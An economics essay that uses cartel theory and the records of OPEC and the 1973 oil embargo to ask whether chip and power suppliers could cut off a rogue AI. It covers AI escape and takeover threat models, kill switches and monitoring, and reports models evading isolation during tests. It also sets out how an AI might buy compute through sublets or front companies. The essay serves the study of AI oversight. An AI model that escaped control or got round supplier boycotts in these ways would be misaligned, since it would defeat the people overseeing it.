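# Cartel stability theory and coalitions that withhold compute or power from an AI

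## Why cartels are hard to hold together, and why the question arises for AI

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output or fix prices to raise their joint profit. Cartels are fragile because a member who quietly breaks the agreement, or defects, usually earns more than the members who keep it. Economists have studied when defection ruins a cartel for some sixty years. A similar problem arises for people who worry about AI systems escaping human control. An AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. The suppliers could form a withholding coalition, agreeing to sell nothing to a particular buyer, but each of them could then profit by selling to it anyway.

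Opinions differ on how much such a coalition could achieve. Optimists argue that people can cut off an AI because it depends on them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argued that an AI that killed everybody at once would probably doom itself too, since people run the power grid and make the spare parts. Pessimists answer that nobody in particular controls the off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but strong systems run across many machines. A reader commenting at Understanding AI, a newsletter, argued that an AI with a use for money would find a way to get some, then pay or persuade people "to be its hands". If there are enough suppliers, at least one will sell to it. RAND, an American research institute, has even considered building a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy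 a rogue one, according to *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), which suggests that RAND's analysts don't count on the off switch alone.

The economic theory of cartels is well developed, but nobody seems to have published a full application of it to a coalition against an AI. Any conclusions about chip and power suppliers are therefore inferences from that theory.

### What a running AI needs from people

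A running AI is a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, loaded onto chips. The chips sit in a data centre, draw power and eventually break. Whoever runs the AI must own or rent compute, the processing capacity of those chips.

Roughly, chips have few suppliers but withholding them works slowly, while power and data-centre space can be cut off at once but have many suppliers. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, at about five to seven years. If only the chipmakers refused to sell, an AI that already had chips could go on for years with a dwindling stock. A data-centre owner or a utility could stop the same chips immediately by cutting the power. But each step of the chip supply chain has only a handful of key firms, and much of the know-how is in engineers' heads, whereas electricity comes from many sources. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the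 energy sector* makes the best case for power as a lever, arguing that a model can be copied but a deployment drawing hundreds of megawatts can't easily move. The essay also concedes that off-grid generation, or spreading the work over many sites, would weaken the lever.

How long people will keep any of this leverage is unclear. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, described what she calls self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots supporting it, could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. She thought this possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

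In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and she expects the software to improve. Lee doubts the hardware, because robot hands have no fine touch and the machines need repair after a few days, while a human body works for decades. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots looked ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't, though the company behind them had grown a lot. He also thinks chip factories depend on so much unwritten knowledge that restarting them from textbooks could take decades. Cotra replies that firms will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that a capable enough system will relearn it by trial and error. She also thinks a far more intelligent system might skip robots and invent tiny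 self-copying machines.

Lee and Cotra both expect a stage before full self-sufficiency in which AI does the thinking and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee expects this stage to come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and she would like somebody to track that number as it shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few "coerced people or willing defectors" start to matter a great deal. Lee doubts it will fall that low while robots still need help, because people have to be physically present at specific sites, such as a mine in Chile.

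The tens of millions of people involved probably don't give a withholding coalition a comfortable margin. Most of them are miners, line workers and drivers who serve the whole economy, and they couldn't withhold anything from an AI without withholding it from everyone else. A supplier can refuse an AI in particular only where it knows, or could find out, who the customer is, as in a chip sale, a compute rental, a hosting deal or a large power contract. An AI that only has to keep running until next month needs one data centre with a grid connection and an owner who will take its money. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the right skills would be much harder for an AI than winning over a small group. That is a fair point about an AI that must run the entire chip industry, but an AI that only needs somewhere to run has to win over only a small group.

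### When one company's switch is enough

While a model runs only on its developer's machines, nobody needs a coalition to stop it, because the developer can do so alone. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for this. It connects to every job in the company's research systems where a model is producing output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the accompanying protections: sandboxes (sealed-off environments) during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and safeguards against misuse after release.

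The 35 seconds are counted from a decision, so someone has to notice a problem first. Under the procedure Axios described in September 2026, an AI monitor reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The developer's switch also works only on the machines connected to it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. To keep running on another firm's systems, a model would need more than a break-in. It would need a full copy of its weights and enough chips to run them. If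 a copy did run elsewhere, the developer could no longer shut it down, and the decision would pass to whoever owned the chips, rented out the servers or sold the power. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the switch for copies run by others as soon as it does so. An AI that can pay raises the same problem, since it can rent what it needs from strangers.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building a lock into chips so that they run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, the think tank says this would still require countries with access to the chips to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips carry the lock. Some party may gain by breaking that agreement too.

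### What a cartel has to get right

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, group the problems cartels face into coordination, cheating and entry. Members must agree on one set of terms when many would be acceptable, and divide the profit in a way that each considers fair. They must stop one another from selling below the agreed price or more than the agreed quantity. They must also keep out new sellers, who are attracted by the high price.

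Suppliers trying to cut off an AI face similar problems. They have to agree on what counts as selling to the AI, which is hard if it buys through a front company. They also have to stop secret sales and worry about outside suppliers, who sell the same good but never joined the agreement. The entry of new suppliers makes cheating more tempting, too. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that if newcomers are going to erode the cartel's profits anyway, a member has less to lose when the others punish it.

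### Stigler's claim

Economists have written most about cheating because of George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Stigler assumed that the firms in an oligopoly (a market with few sellers) had already agreed on their prices. A member who can secretly break the agreement then earns more than by keeping it, so the cartel must enforce its terms. Enforcement consists mostly of detecting price cuts, chiefly by watching which sellers gain customers. A cartel that detects cheating slowly can limit the damage by keeping its price only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or by confining itself to the parts of the market it can police.

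Stigler could point to many cases in which secret price-cutting brought down a conspiracy, from the pools of the 1880s to the electrical conspiracies of his own time. He conceded that the record is biased, since conspiracies that hold together are less likely to come to light, and he claimed only that no conspiracy can neglect enforcement. Many economists nonetheless took from him the lesson that cartels always fail.

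### What repeated dealing changes

A cartel whose members deal with each other only once is a prisoners' dilemma. Each seller earns more by cheating, whatever the others do, but when all of them cheat, they all end up worse off than if they had all kept to the agreement. Sellers usually meet again, though, so a member who cheats gains today but may lose the cartel's profits in later periods. Whether cheating is profitable overall therefore depends on how much the member values future profit. Economists measure this with the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. At d = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

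James Friedman put the argument into its modern form in 1971, and Ivaldi and colleagues work through the simplest version. Suppose n sellers offer the same good at the same unit cost, and buyers choose the cheapest seller. At the monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit, the sellers make a total of M each period and split it equally. Everyone understands that if any seller undercuts this price, all of them will sell at cost from then on and earn no profit.

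A seller who keeps the agreement earns M/n in every period. Discounted to today, that comes to

M/n × (1 + d + d² + d³ + …).

If S is the sum in brackets, then dS is the same sum without its leading 1, so S − dS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is therefore worth M / (n(1 − d)).

A seller who cheats by cutting its price by a cent takes every customer and earns almost all of M for one period. It earns nothing after that, so cheating is worth about M in total.

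The agreement holds if keeping it is worth at least as much as cheating:

M / (n(1 − d)) ≥ M.

M cancels. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves 1/n ≥ 1 − d, or

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two sellers, the threshold for d is 1/2. Let M be $100 and d be 0.6. Each honest seller gets $50 a period, worth 50/0.4 = $125 today, which is more than the $100 from cheating. If d drops to 0.4, staying honest is worth only about $83 and both sellers cheat. Adding a third seller at d = 0.6 also makes cheating more profitable than honesty, because each seller's share falls to $33.33 a period, again worth about $83. An extra seller makes the cartel harder to sustain because each member earns less by staying honest and has more customers to take from the others.

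The threshold is high for large groups (0.9 for ten sellers, 0.99 for a hundred), but in this model they can meet it if they react quickly to cheating. A period is the time a cheat can sell before the others react. If d depends only on the interest rate r per period, so that d = 1/(1 + r), the condition becomes r ≤ 1/(n − 1). At an interest rate of 12 per cent a year, the agreement can hold with at most nine sellers if the others need a year to react. If they need a month, the rate per period is about 1 per cent, and the agreement can hold with about a hundred.

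M cancelled only because we assumed the market is the same size in every period. In 1986 Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner found that when demand varies, a boom makes cheating more attractive, so the cartel has to lower its price to stay together. If today's market is worth k times the usual M and later periods return to normal, two sellers can hold the full monopoly price only if d/(1 − d) ≥ k. For a market ten times its usual size, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, so one very large order can tempt a member who would otherwise keep to the agreement.

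The model also assumes that everybody sees the cheating one period later, an assumption Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped in 1984. In their version, a seller who sees the price fall can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers have bought less. The sellers respond with a price war either way, and the prospect of one deters cheating. Stigler would have read such price wars as cartels collapsing, but in Green and Porter's model they can be how a cartel survives.

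This is a weaker refutation of Stigler than it may seem. A discount factor above the threshold makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because selling at cost in every period is also a stable outcome. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory gives little guidance on which outcome an industry will reach. The punishment must also be one the other firms would carry out. In the simple model it is, because once everyone else sells at cost, no firm gains by charging more. But firms would need some further reason to impose a harsher penalty that costs them money. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that theory can't predict whether the temptation to cheat will outweigh the profit from colluding. In the studies they survey, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and some survived for decades.

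## Why OPEC and other cartels have broken down

Theory does not settle whether cheating usually destroys a cartel. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), the usual example of a cartel, has lasted 66 years even though its members cheat nearly all the time. Angola and the United Arab Emirates have both left since 2024, but they did so openly, after disputes with other members over how much they could sell.

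### How OPEC's quotas work

Five oil-exporting countries founded OPEC in 1960, and since 1982 it has assigned its members formal quotas, which cap the oil each may pump per day. If enough members stay under their caps, less oil reaches the market and the price rises. OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, now sets output targets in much the same way.

OPEC's members decide by consensus, so any government can block a decision. They divide total output according to each member's capacity, the most it could keep pumping. A member that persuades the others it has more capacity can ask for a higher quota, which gives every government a reason to argue about the estimates. No court enforces the quotas. A member that exceeds its quota risks angering the others, and occasionally a big producer floods the market in response, but usually nothing happens.

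### How often members cheat

Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared monthly oil output with quotas from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 per cent of the time, and all but two members were over theirs more than 80 per cent of the time. The nine main members exceeded their quotas by 10 per cent on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When a member did stay under its quota, the reason was often a strike or an accident.

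Overproduction alone doesn't prove that OPEC's quotas are useless. If members always pump 10 per cent too much, OPEC can set the quotas about 10 per cent too low and get the output it wants. Colgan therefore looked for other signs that quotas hold production down. When OPEC changed a member's quota, the member's output hardly followed. Among the nine main producers, quota changes accounted for at most 1.8 per cent of the month-to-month variation in output. Countries that joined OPEC also kept raising their output at almost the same rate as before.

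Colgan compared how fast 42 oil-producing countries use up their reserves. OPEC members used theirs more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for factors such as reserves per person and the risk of investing in the country. Countries with a lot of oil and few people can extract it slowly, whether or not they belong to OPEC. Colgan concluded that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

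Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations accepted that quotas predict output poorly, but he doubted the comparison of countries before and after they join OPEC, since a country may join because its oil output is rising fast. One of Colgan's own figures also leaves some room for doubt. Members other than Saudi Arabia pumped 6.6 per cent less than his model predicted, which in 2009 came to 1.6 million barrels a day, or 2 per cent of the world market. Colgan thinks that is too little to matter much, but people find it hard to use less oil at short notice. If they cut their purchases by only 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, losing 2 per cent of supply would raise the price by about 20 per cent, at least until other producers filled the gap.

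Economists who look at costs find more market power. When cheap oil stays in the ground while other producers pump expensive oil, the world spends more than necessary for the same amount. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, estimated this waste using detailed data on the crude oil market from 1970 to 2014, and attributed between $105 billion and $163 billion of it to OPEC's market power.

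The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the market power could belong mostly to Saudi Arabia. Colgan grants that the Saudis probably have some, and that they seem to keep spare capacity and use it strategically. He also finds weak evidence that they deplete their reserves unusually slowly. A producer of that size may gain from holding back even if nobody else does, in which case its restraint is little evidence of whether a group can keep a promise. Much of OPEC's success may therefore be the work of one member, which would limit its use as a model for a withholding coalition.

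### Why OPEC survives the cheating

Governments may value OPEC membership for its diplomatic benefits even if the quotas do little. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank, calls OPEC "more a political club than an effective oil cartel". Colgan agrees, and estimates that an OPEC member receives diplomats from about nine more countries than a similar oil producer outside it. Ecuador joined in 1973, and by 1975 eleven more countries had sent representatives. After it suspended its membership in 1992, no new countries sent representatives and Poland withdrew its own. When it rejoined in 2007, it gained eighteen new embassies and consulates within five years. Other things also changed in those years, so Ecuador's case is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern holds across Colgan's whole sample from 1945 to 2000.

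Cheating may also be part of the bargain. Lisa Blaydes, a political scientist whose work Colgan discusses, argues that the oil-rich members let the poorer ones exceed their quotas by more, as a way of dividing the profits. Colgan objects that she never shows there are cartel profits to divide. But if Blaydes is right, some of the recorded cheating is a payment for staying in the cartel, and counting breaches makes the agreement look less effective than it is.

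Some OPEC members once acted much more like a withholding coalition. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers refused to sell oil to the United States and several other countries. The embargo officially lasted five months, but the producers were already relaxing their production cuts by the end of the year. Oil companies rerouted their cargoes, sending Arab oil to countries that were still allowed to buy it and other oil to the countries that weren't. Long-term contracts covered much of the oil and made rerouting harder, but by Colgan's account the world lost only 2 to 4 per cent of its supply, for a few months at most. He blames the queues at American petrol stations on the government's price controls.

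Oil prices jumped in 1973, but Colgan attributes this mainly to things OPEC did that year other than the embargo, such as raising the official prices on which oil companies paid tax. The embargo failed to keep oil from its targets because they could buy from other sellers. An AI might get around a boycott in the same way, by renting chips from a firm that had rented them from a coalition member.

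### What the wider record shows

OPEC is only one case, and an unusual one because its members are governments. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels out of their 2006 survey, reasoning that governments want stability and influence as well as profit. They gathered statistical studies of four kinds of private cartel: convicted cartels, legal international cartels, legal domestic cartels and legal export cartels. They also included case studies of nineteen industries, from Swedish beer to ocean shipping, covering fifty separate cartel episodes.

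These cartels are not a random sample. Prosecutors chose some and historians chose others, often because good records had survived or the story was interesting. The direction of the bias is unclear. Successful cartels are more likely to stay hidden, as Stigler conceded, but an attempt that fell apart after two meetings probably left no records either.

In statistical studies, the average life of a cartel ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The highest figure comes from Japanese export cartels, which had state support. An average of about five years describes few actual cartels. Among international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six. De Beers's diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down, while the railway cartels of the American Midwest averaged 1.7 years. Cartels also often collapse and re-form, so the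 average depends on whether one counts one long cartel or several short ones.

A typical lifespan of five years is not obviously bad for a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow point out that more than 60 per cent of new American firms close within five years of entering a market. But five years may be too short for some purposes, such as a boycott of an AI by chipmakers alone. The chipmakers would have to hold together until the AI's existing chips wore out, which would probably take longer.

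### What ends a cartel

The statistical studies give very different answers about why cartels fail, as the shares below show.

| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitutes | Outside shocks such as war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 23 cartels | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, 29 cartels | 59% | 41% | not given |
| Griffin, 54 cartels | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow, 71 cartels | 24% | 16% | 42% |

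Griffin attributed some breakdowns to more than one cause, so his figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Antitrust cases ended the remaining 18 per cent of the cartels in Suslow's sample. The first column of figures combines members who secretly undercut the others with members who demanded a bigger share and left when refused. Only the first group cheated, so the column supports Stigler's view less strongly than it may seem to.

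In the case studies, new sellers entering the market ended just over a third of the fifty episodes, and quarrels over terms ended about a quarter. The two world wars ended 15 per cent, and legal action ended a little over 10 per cent. Cheating ended only three episodes. In many of the industries, historians who studied the cartel said that cheating was not a problem, but quarrels over terms troubled almost every cartel in the group.

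Some cartels break down soon after they form because their members disagree. Makers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, tried to fix prices in January 1990, but one of the major producers refused to go along, and the attempt was over by November. A cartel can also break down when its members lose the ability to punish cheating. The First World War stopped German bromine producers from exporting, so they could no longer retaliate against Dow Chemical, their American partner in the cartel. Dow promptly began selling in the regions the agreement had reserved for the Germans, and the cartel ended.

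This case suggests that the survey's main finding, that cheating rarely ends cartels, applies to those that have found ways to deal with it. Levenstein and Suslow report that the lasting cartels in their sample had set up joint sales offices or regular reporting so that members could see what the others were selling, and by then cheating had become a secondary problem. They add that industries where cheating continues after a formal agreement often can't sustain a cartel at all. The economist Paul MacAvoy blamed cheating for the failure of the nineteenth-century American railway cartels, which had no good way to prevent it. Chip or power suppliers that had just agreed to cut off an AI would be in a similar position to those railways, at least at first.

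Members of a cartel get better at bargaining with each other over time, and cartels formed by people who have tried to form one before tend to last longer. But the threat from new entrants grows, because outsiders attracted by the high price need some years to build capacity. In a study by Andrew Dick, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth.

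### When outsiders sell instead

Salt producers formed the first known price-fixing cartel in the United States and spent much of the nineteenth century trying to make one work. They agreed on prices, limited output and divided up territories, and some state regulators helped them. Levenstein found that each attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy for new producers to start making salt. Other historians reached the same conclusion about the distillers of the late nineteenth century.

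The failure of the International Tin Agreement in 1985 was more expensive. The agreement was a pact between the governments of countries that mined tin and countries that bought it. Its managers tried to keep the price within a set range by limiting exports from the producing members, and by buying and storing tin when the price fell towards the bottom of the range. This worked for decades, with interruptions. By the early 1980s, though, they were defending a price well above what it would otherwise have been. Brazil, which had never joined, was opening large new mines, and makers of drinks cans were switching to aluminium.

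The managers kept buying tin, increasingly with borrowed money. In October 1985 they told the London Metal Exchange that they had run out of money. The exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved over the following months. Cheating played a part, since some tin had been smuggled out of member countries, but the agreement could probably have survived that. The managers couldn't keep buying the surplus that the agreement's high price had created.

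### Leaving in the open: OPEC in 2026

On 28 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates, an OPEC member for 59 years, announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The US-Israeli war with Iran had begun two months earlier and was disrupting oil shipments throughout the Gulf.

The Emirates said it left OPEC to prioritize expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. It had spent years asking for a higher quota, and Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, also traces the decision to years of growing tension. According to a Russian trade magazine, Внешнеэкономические связи (2026), Abu Dhabi left because it felt that its Arab allies had failed to protect it from Iranian attacks. These explanations can all be true, since a government with an old grievance about its quota might well act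 on it when it was also angry about something else.

By September the Emirates was pumping 3.917 million barrels of crude a day, according to OPEC figures reported in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That was 15 per cent more than in February, and 470,000 barrels a day more than its May quota would have been. The International Energy Agency's estimate for September was higher, at 4.4 million. The Emirates' state oil company says the data are wrong but hasn't said how.

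Analysts disagree about how much of the 470,000 barrels OPEC membership had been holding back. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy, a research firm, says that leaving OPEC "clearly helped". Richard Bronze of another firm, Energy Aspects, thinks the main reason is that the Emirates was willing to take risks and restart exports earlier than its neighbours. It rapidly expanded transfers of oil between ships to get its crude past the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf.

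Bronze's explanation looks stronger for the months so far. Apart from Oman, the other OPEC+ members in the region were pumping less than their quotas allowed, so the war was limiting them, not the quotas. The Emirates could also perhaps have pumped almost as much by staying in and cheating. Their surplus comes to about 14 per cent of their would-be quota, and OPEC's main members exceeded theirs by 10 per cent on average in Colgan's data without leaving. The exit may matter more once the war no longer limits anybody and the new capacity is ready.

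OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35 to 31 per cent without the United Arab Emirates, according to US government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

Iraq, a founding member and OPEC's second-largest producer, may be the next to leave. An independent review put its capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low, and its deputy prime minister for energy wants a quota of 5.9 million. On 30 November, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving (Gulf Times, *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash*, 2026). One of them, a senior Iraqi official, said that Saudi Arabia had rejected the request for a higher quota. The United States had also reportedly pressed Iraq and Venezuela to leave. On 29 November,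 Iraq had held up the capacity review, and OPEC+ ended its meeting without output targets for 2027.

Iraq's oil ministry denied the reports the same day. In a statement carried by Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026), it called its position on the review "purely technical" and said no country had put pressure on it. The Saudi energy minister said on 1 December that OPEC was not breaking up, but on 5 December Arab Times' *OPEC is in pain!* (2026) was still describing a founding member's threat to withdraw. The ministry had issued a similar denial in June, when Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026) noted that oil exports bring in about 90 per cent of the country's revenue. Iraq is still a member, and the leaks may be a way of bargaining for a higher quota. But such a threat works only because members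 can leave, as the Emirates has just done and as Angola did in 2024, also after a dispute over its quota.

Stigler's remedy for secret cheating, watching sales closely, may well deter a member that wants to stay, but it does nothing about one that announces its departure and then sells as much as it likes. A chip or power supplier might leave a withholding coalition because it thought the AI less dangerous than the others did, or because it was losing more business than they were. The coalition could require long notice, but a member could break that promise too. Under OPEC's statute, a withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year, yet the Emirates left after three days' notice. A law against supplying the AI would be harder to escape, because it would bind a supplier whether or not it was still a member.

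## How refusing to supply an AI differs from a price cartel

OPEC's troubles suggest a simple argument that nobody can keep chips and power from an AI that will pay for them:

1. Cutting off the AI takes the cooperation of many suppliers.
2. Each supplier can profit by selling to the AI in secret.
3. For at least a few suppliers, that profit exceeds what they expect to lose by selling.
4. A few sellers are enough to keep the AI running.

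If all four premises hold, the AI stays supplied. Cartel economics is relevant to the claims about profit and loss, since Stigler and Friedman made the same claims about firms that fix prices. Studies of cartels don't show how many suppliers must refuse to cut off the AI, or how few must sell to keep it supplied, because those numbers depend on facts about chips and electricity.

If a few sellers are enough to supply an AI, an agreement among 200 firms could fail even if 197 of them kept to it. A few sellers are most likely to be enough for a small AI. An AI that needs a thousand chips could run in a small part of one data centre, while one that needs a million would have to deal with the largest owners, which are easier to watch. But a large AI that lost its supply could perhaps run fewer copies of itself, or run more slowly, until it found more chips.

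### What each agreement asks of its members

A price cartel raises its members' earnings by selling less to everyone. Suppose the members cut output by 10 per cent and buyers reduce their purchases by half a per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price. The price rises by about 20 per cent, and revenue by about 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The members also save the cost of producing what they no longer sell. Each member would like to cheat, but even those that keep to the agreement are better off than they would be with no cartel.

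Members of a withholding coalition agree to sell nothing to one buyer, and they lose money by keeping the agreement. Suppose an AI wants to rent 1,000 chips for 720 hours, about a month. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the rent would normally be $1.44 million, but the AI offers ten times as much. A supplier that refuses can probably rent the chips to somebody else at the usual price, so it loses the difference, $12.96 million. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, it also loses most of the ordinary rent.

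In return, the supplier gets a smaller chance of disaster, but so do suppliers that never joined and any member that sells to the AI while the others refuse. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can keep it from people who didn't contribute. Price cartels also help outsiders, as the tin producers helped Brazil's mines, but a cartel member collects the higher price on everything it sells. A coalition member gains only the lower risk, which it could have had without refusing to sell.

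A single cheat can also do far more damage to a withholding coalition than to a price cartel. If an OPEC member pumps an extra 100,000 barrels a day, it adds about 0.1 per cent to world supply and might lower the price by 1 per cent for a while. OPEC has survived cheating on that scale for decades. But a single owner of 1,000 chips could supply everything the AI in the example asked for. If 99 per cent of suppliers kept their word, a price cartel would still get nearly all of its extra profit, while a withholding coalition might achieve nothing.

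The loyal members of a price cartel can also make up for cheating by cutting their own output to keep the total down. *The Real Oil Problem*, by the oil economist M. A. Adelman (Regulation, 2004), describes how Saudi Arabia did this for OPEC in the early 1980s while the other members pumped freely. This was expensive, but it held the price up for several years. By late 1985 Saudi exports were close to zero, and the country gave up and matched everyone else's prices. A chip owner that already refuses to supply the AI has nothing left to cut, so it can't make up for somebody else's sale.

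A withholding coalition also can't use the simplest punishment for cheating, which is for everyone to go back to competing. The 1 − 1/n threshold for a price cartel depends on that threat. If the members of a withholding coalition went back to competing, they would all sell to the AI, which is what they were trying to prevent. Suppliers who fear the AI wouldn't carry out the threat, so the coalition needs other penalties.

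The coalition has one advantage over a price cartel, because its members may fear the AI. A supplier that thinks its own sale might end in catastrophe has a reason to refuse even if nobody would find out, whereas a firm in a price cartel has no reason to charge the agreed price when it could cheat undetected.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In 1973, Arab oil producers cut output for everyone and also placed an embargo on particular countries, refusing to sell to them. People often treat these two measures as one. The embargo failed because its targets could buy elsewhere.

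According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005), Arab oil ministers agreed on 17 October to produce 5 per cent less than in September and to cut a further 5 per cent each month, but they turned down a joint embargo. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates announced embargoes on the United States the next day anyway, and Saudi Arabia followed on 19 October, after President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel. Arab producers also embargoed the Netherlands, Portugal and South Africa. Iraq, which had walked out of the ministers' meeting because it wanted harsher measures, then announced its own embargo but raised its output.

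American imports of Arab oil fell by 98 per cent, from 1.2 million barrels a day before the embargo to 18,000 by February, according to *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of the big oil companies. Total American supplies fell by only 7.4 per cent. Iran and Venezuela hadn't joined the embargo, and Iran's sales to the United States doubled. Sampson thinks the Americans lost a somewhat larger share of their oil than other countries did. Adelman put them slightly behind Japan and slightly ahead of western Europe, and suspected that even those differences were statistical accidents. In July 1973, three months before the embargo, he had predicted that diverted cargoes would cancel its effect.

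The Netherlands is an even clearer case, because its government expected a severe shortage, banning Sunday driving in November and introducing petrol rationing in January. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004), a study based on Dutch government archives, found that the country's crude stocks stayed above the previous year's level throughout the embargo and were as much as 30 per cent higher by March. It calls the rationing superfluous and concludes that some countries the Arabs counted as friends suffered more than the Dutch.

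The oil companies were responsible for most of this. Shell decided to spread the shortage evenly among its customers and sent the Dutch more oil from Nigeria and Iran, some of which would otherwise have gone to Britain. The British government pressed Shell and BP to favour Britain, and they refused. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor whom Sampson quotes, said that in the Netherlands the companies "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent".

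Some producers also ignored violations of the embargo. An oilman told Time's *From Output Squeeze to Price Embargo* that a tanker could leave Libya for a permitted destination, switch papers and go anywhere, and that the Libyans didn't care. Hellema and his co-authors think some exporters had no interest in checking where their oil ended up. Nobody knows how much oil was diverted this way, but the Dutch hardly needed it because so much was available legally.

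The general output cut had more effect, though its size is disputed. Yergin (2023), in *The 1973 Oil Crisis*, puts the net loss at 9 per cent of world supply, or 14 per cent of internationally traded oil. Colgan's figure was 2 to 4 per cent. Joel Darmstadter, in Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, says that OPEC's production stayed essentially flat during the war and for some time after it. Everyone agrees that prices rose enormously, and Adelman and Yergin both attribute much of the rise to panic among buyers. Like an ordinary price cartel, the cut hurt friends and enemies alike and made the producers richer.

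A coalition against an AI couldn't succeed by cutting total supply, as price cartels have. If chip owners rented out fewer chips to everybody, the price would go up, and an AI willing to pay ten times the usual rent would be among the last customers to go without. The coalition would have to refuse to supply the AI specifically, a tactic that has failed before.

The 1973 oil embargo failed without much cheating by the big producers, so the pessimistic argument doesn't much need its claim about secret profits. Chips sublet in good faith could likewise keep the AI running. Spare capacity among outsiders can also weaken an embargo. Yergin says the Arab producers' 1967 embargo failed because the market was in surplus and American wells could pump more. By the autumn of 1973 only about 1 per cent of the world's capacity was spare, but rerouting oil was still enough to defeat the embargo.

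The comparison with oil is too pessimistic in some respects. An exporter loses track of its oil once the tanker leaves port, but rented chips stay in the owner's building, and the owner can switch them off. Electricity is even harder to reroute, because it can't reach a data centre that has no connection to the supplier. A cloud company might also fear the AI as much as the other suppliers do, whereas Shell had no quarrel with the Dutch. Stobaugh thought an embargo was easier to enforce through four companies than through a hundred, which might help a coalition at the stages of the chip trade with few firms.

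### When a supplier will keep refusing

Whether a supplier sells to the AI, for example by renting it chips for a month, depends on what the supplier gains and what it risks.

It would earn an extra profit g, compared with renting them to its next-best customer. There is a chance q that somebody catches it. If that happens, it pays a penalty F and loses honest business worth V, because customers leave or a regulator takes away its licence. Its expected loss from getting caught is therefore q(F + V). The sale also raises the chance of a disaster by Δ, and a disaster would cost the supplier L, which adds an expected loss of ΔL. The supplier keeps refusing if the gain is no larger than the two losses together:

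g ≤ q(F + V) + ΔL.

The formula assumes that the supplier is risk-neutral and cares only about profit. A risk-averse firm, or one whose owner thinks the sale is wrong, would refuse more often than the formula predicts.

Friedman's condition for a price cartel is a special case. With n sellers sharing a monopoly profit of M, a cheat takes all of M today instead of its share M/n, so g = M − M/n. The others are certain to notice, so q = 1. There is no fine and no disaster, so F and ΔL are zero. V is the cartel profit the cheat gives up from the next period on, which is worth M/n × d/(1 − d) today. Putting these into the condition gives

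M − M/n ≤ M/n × d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as before.

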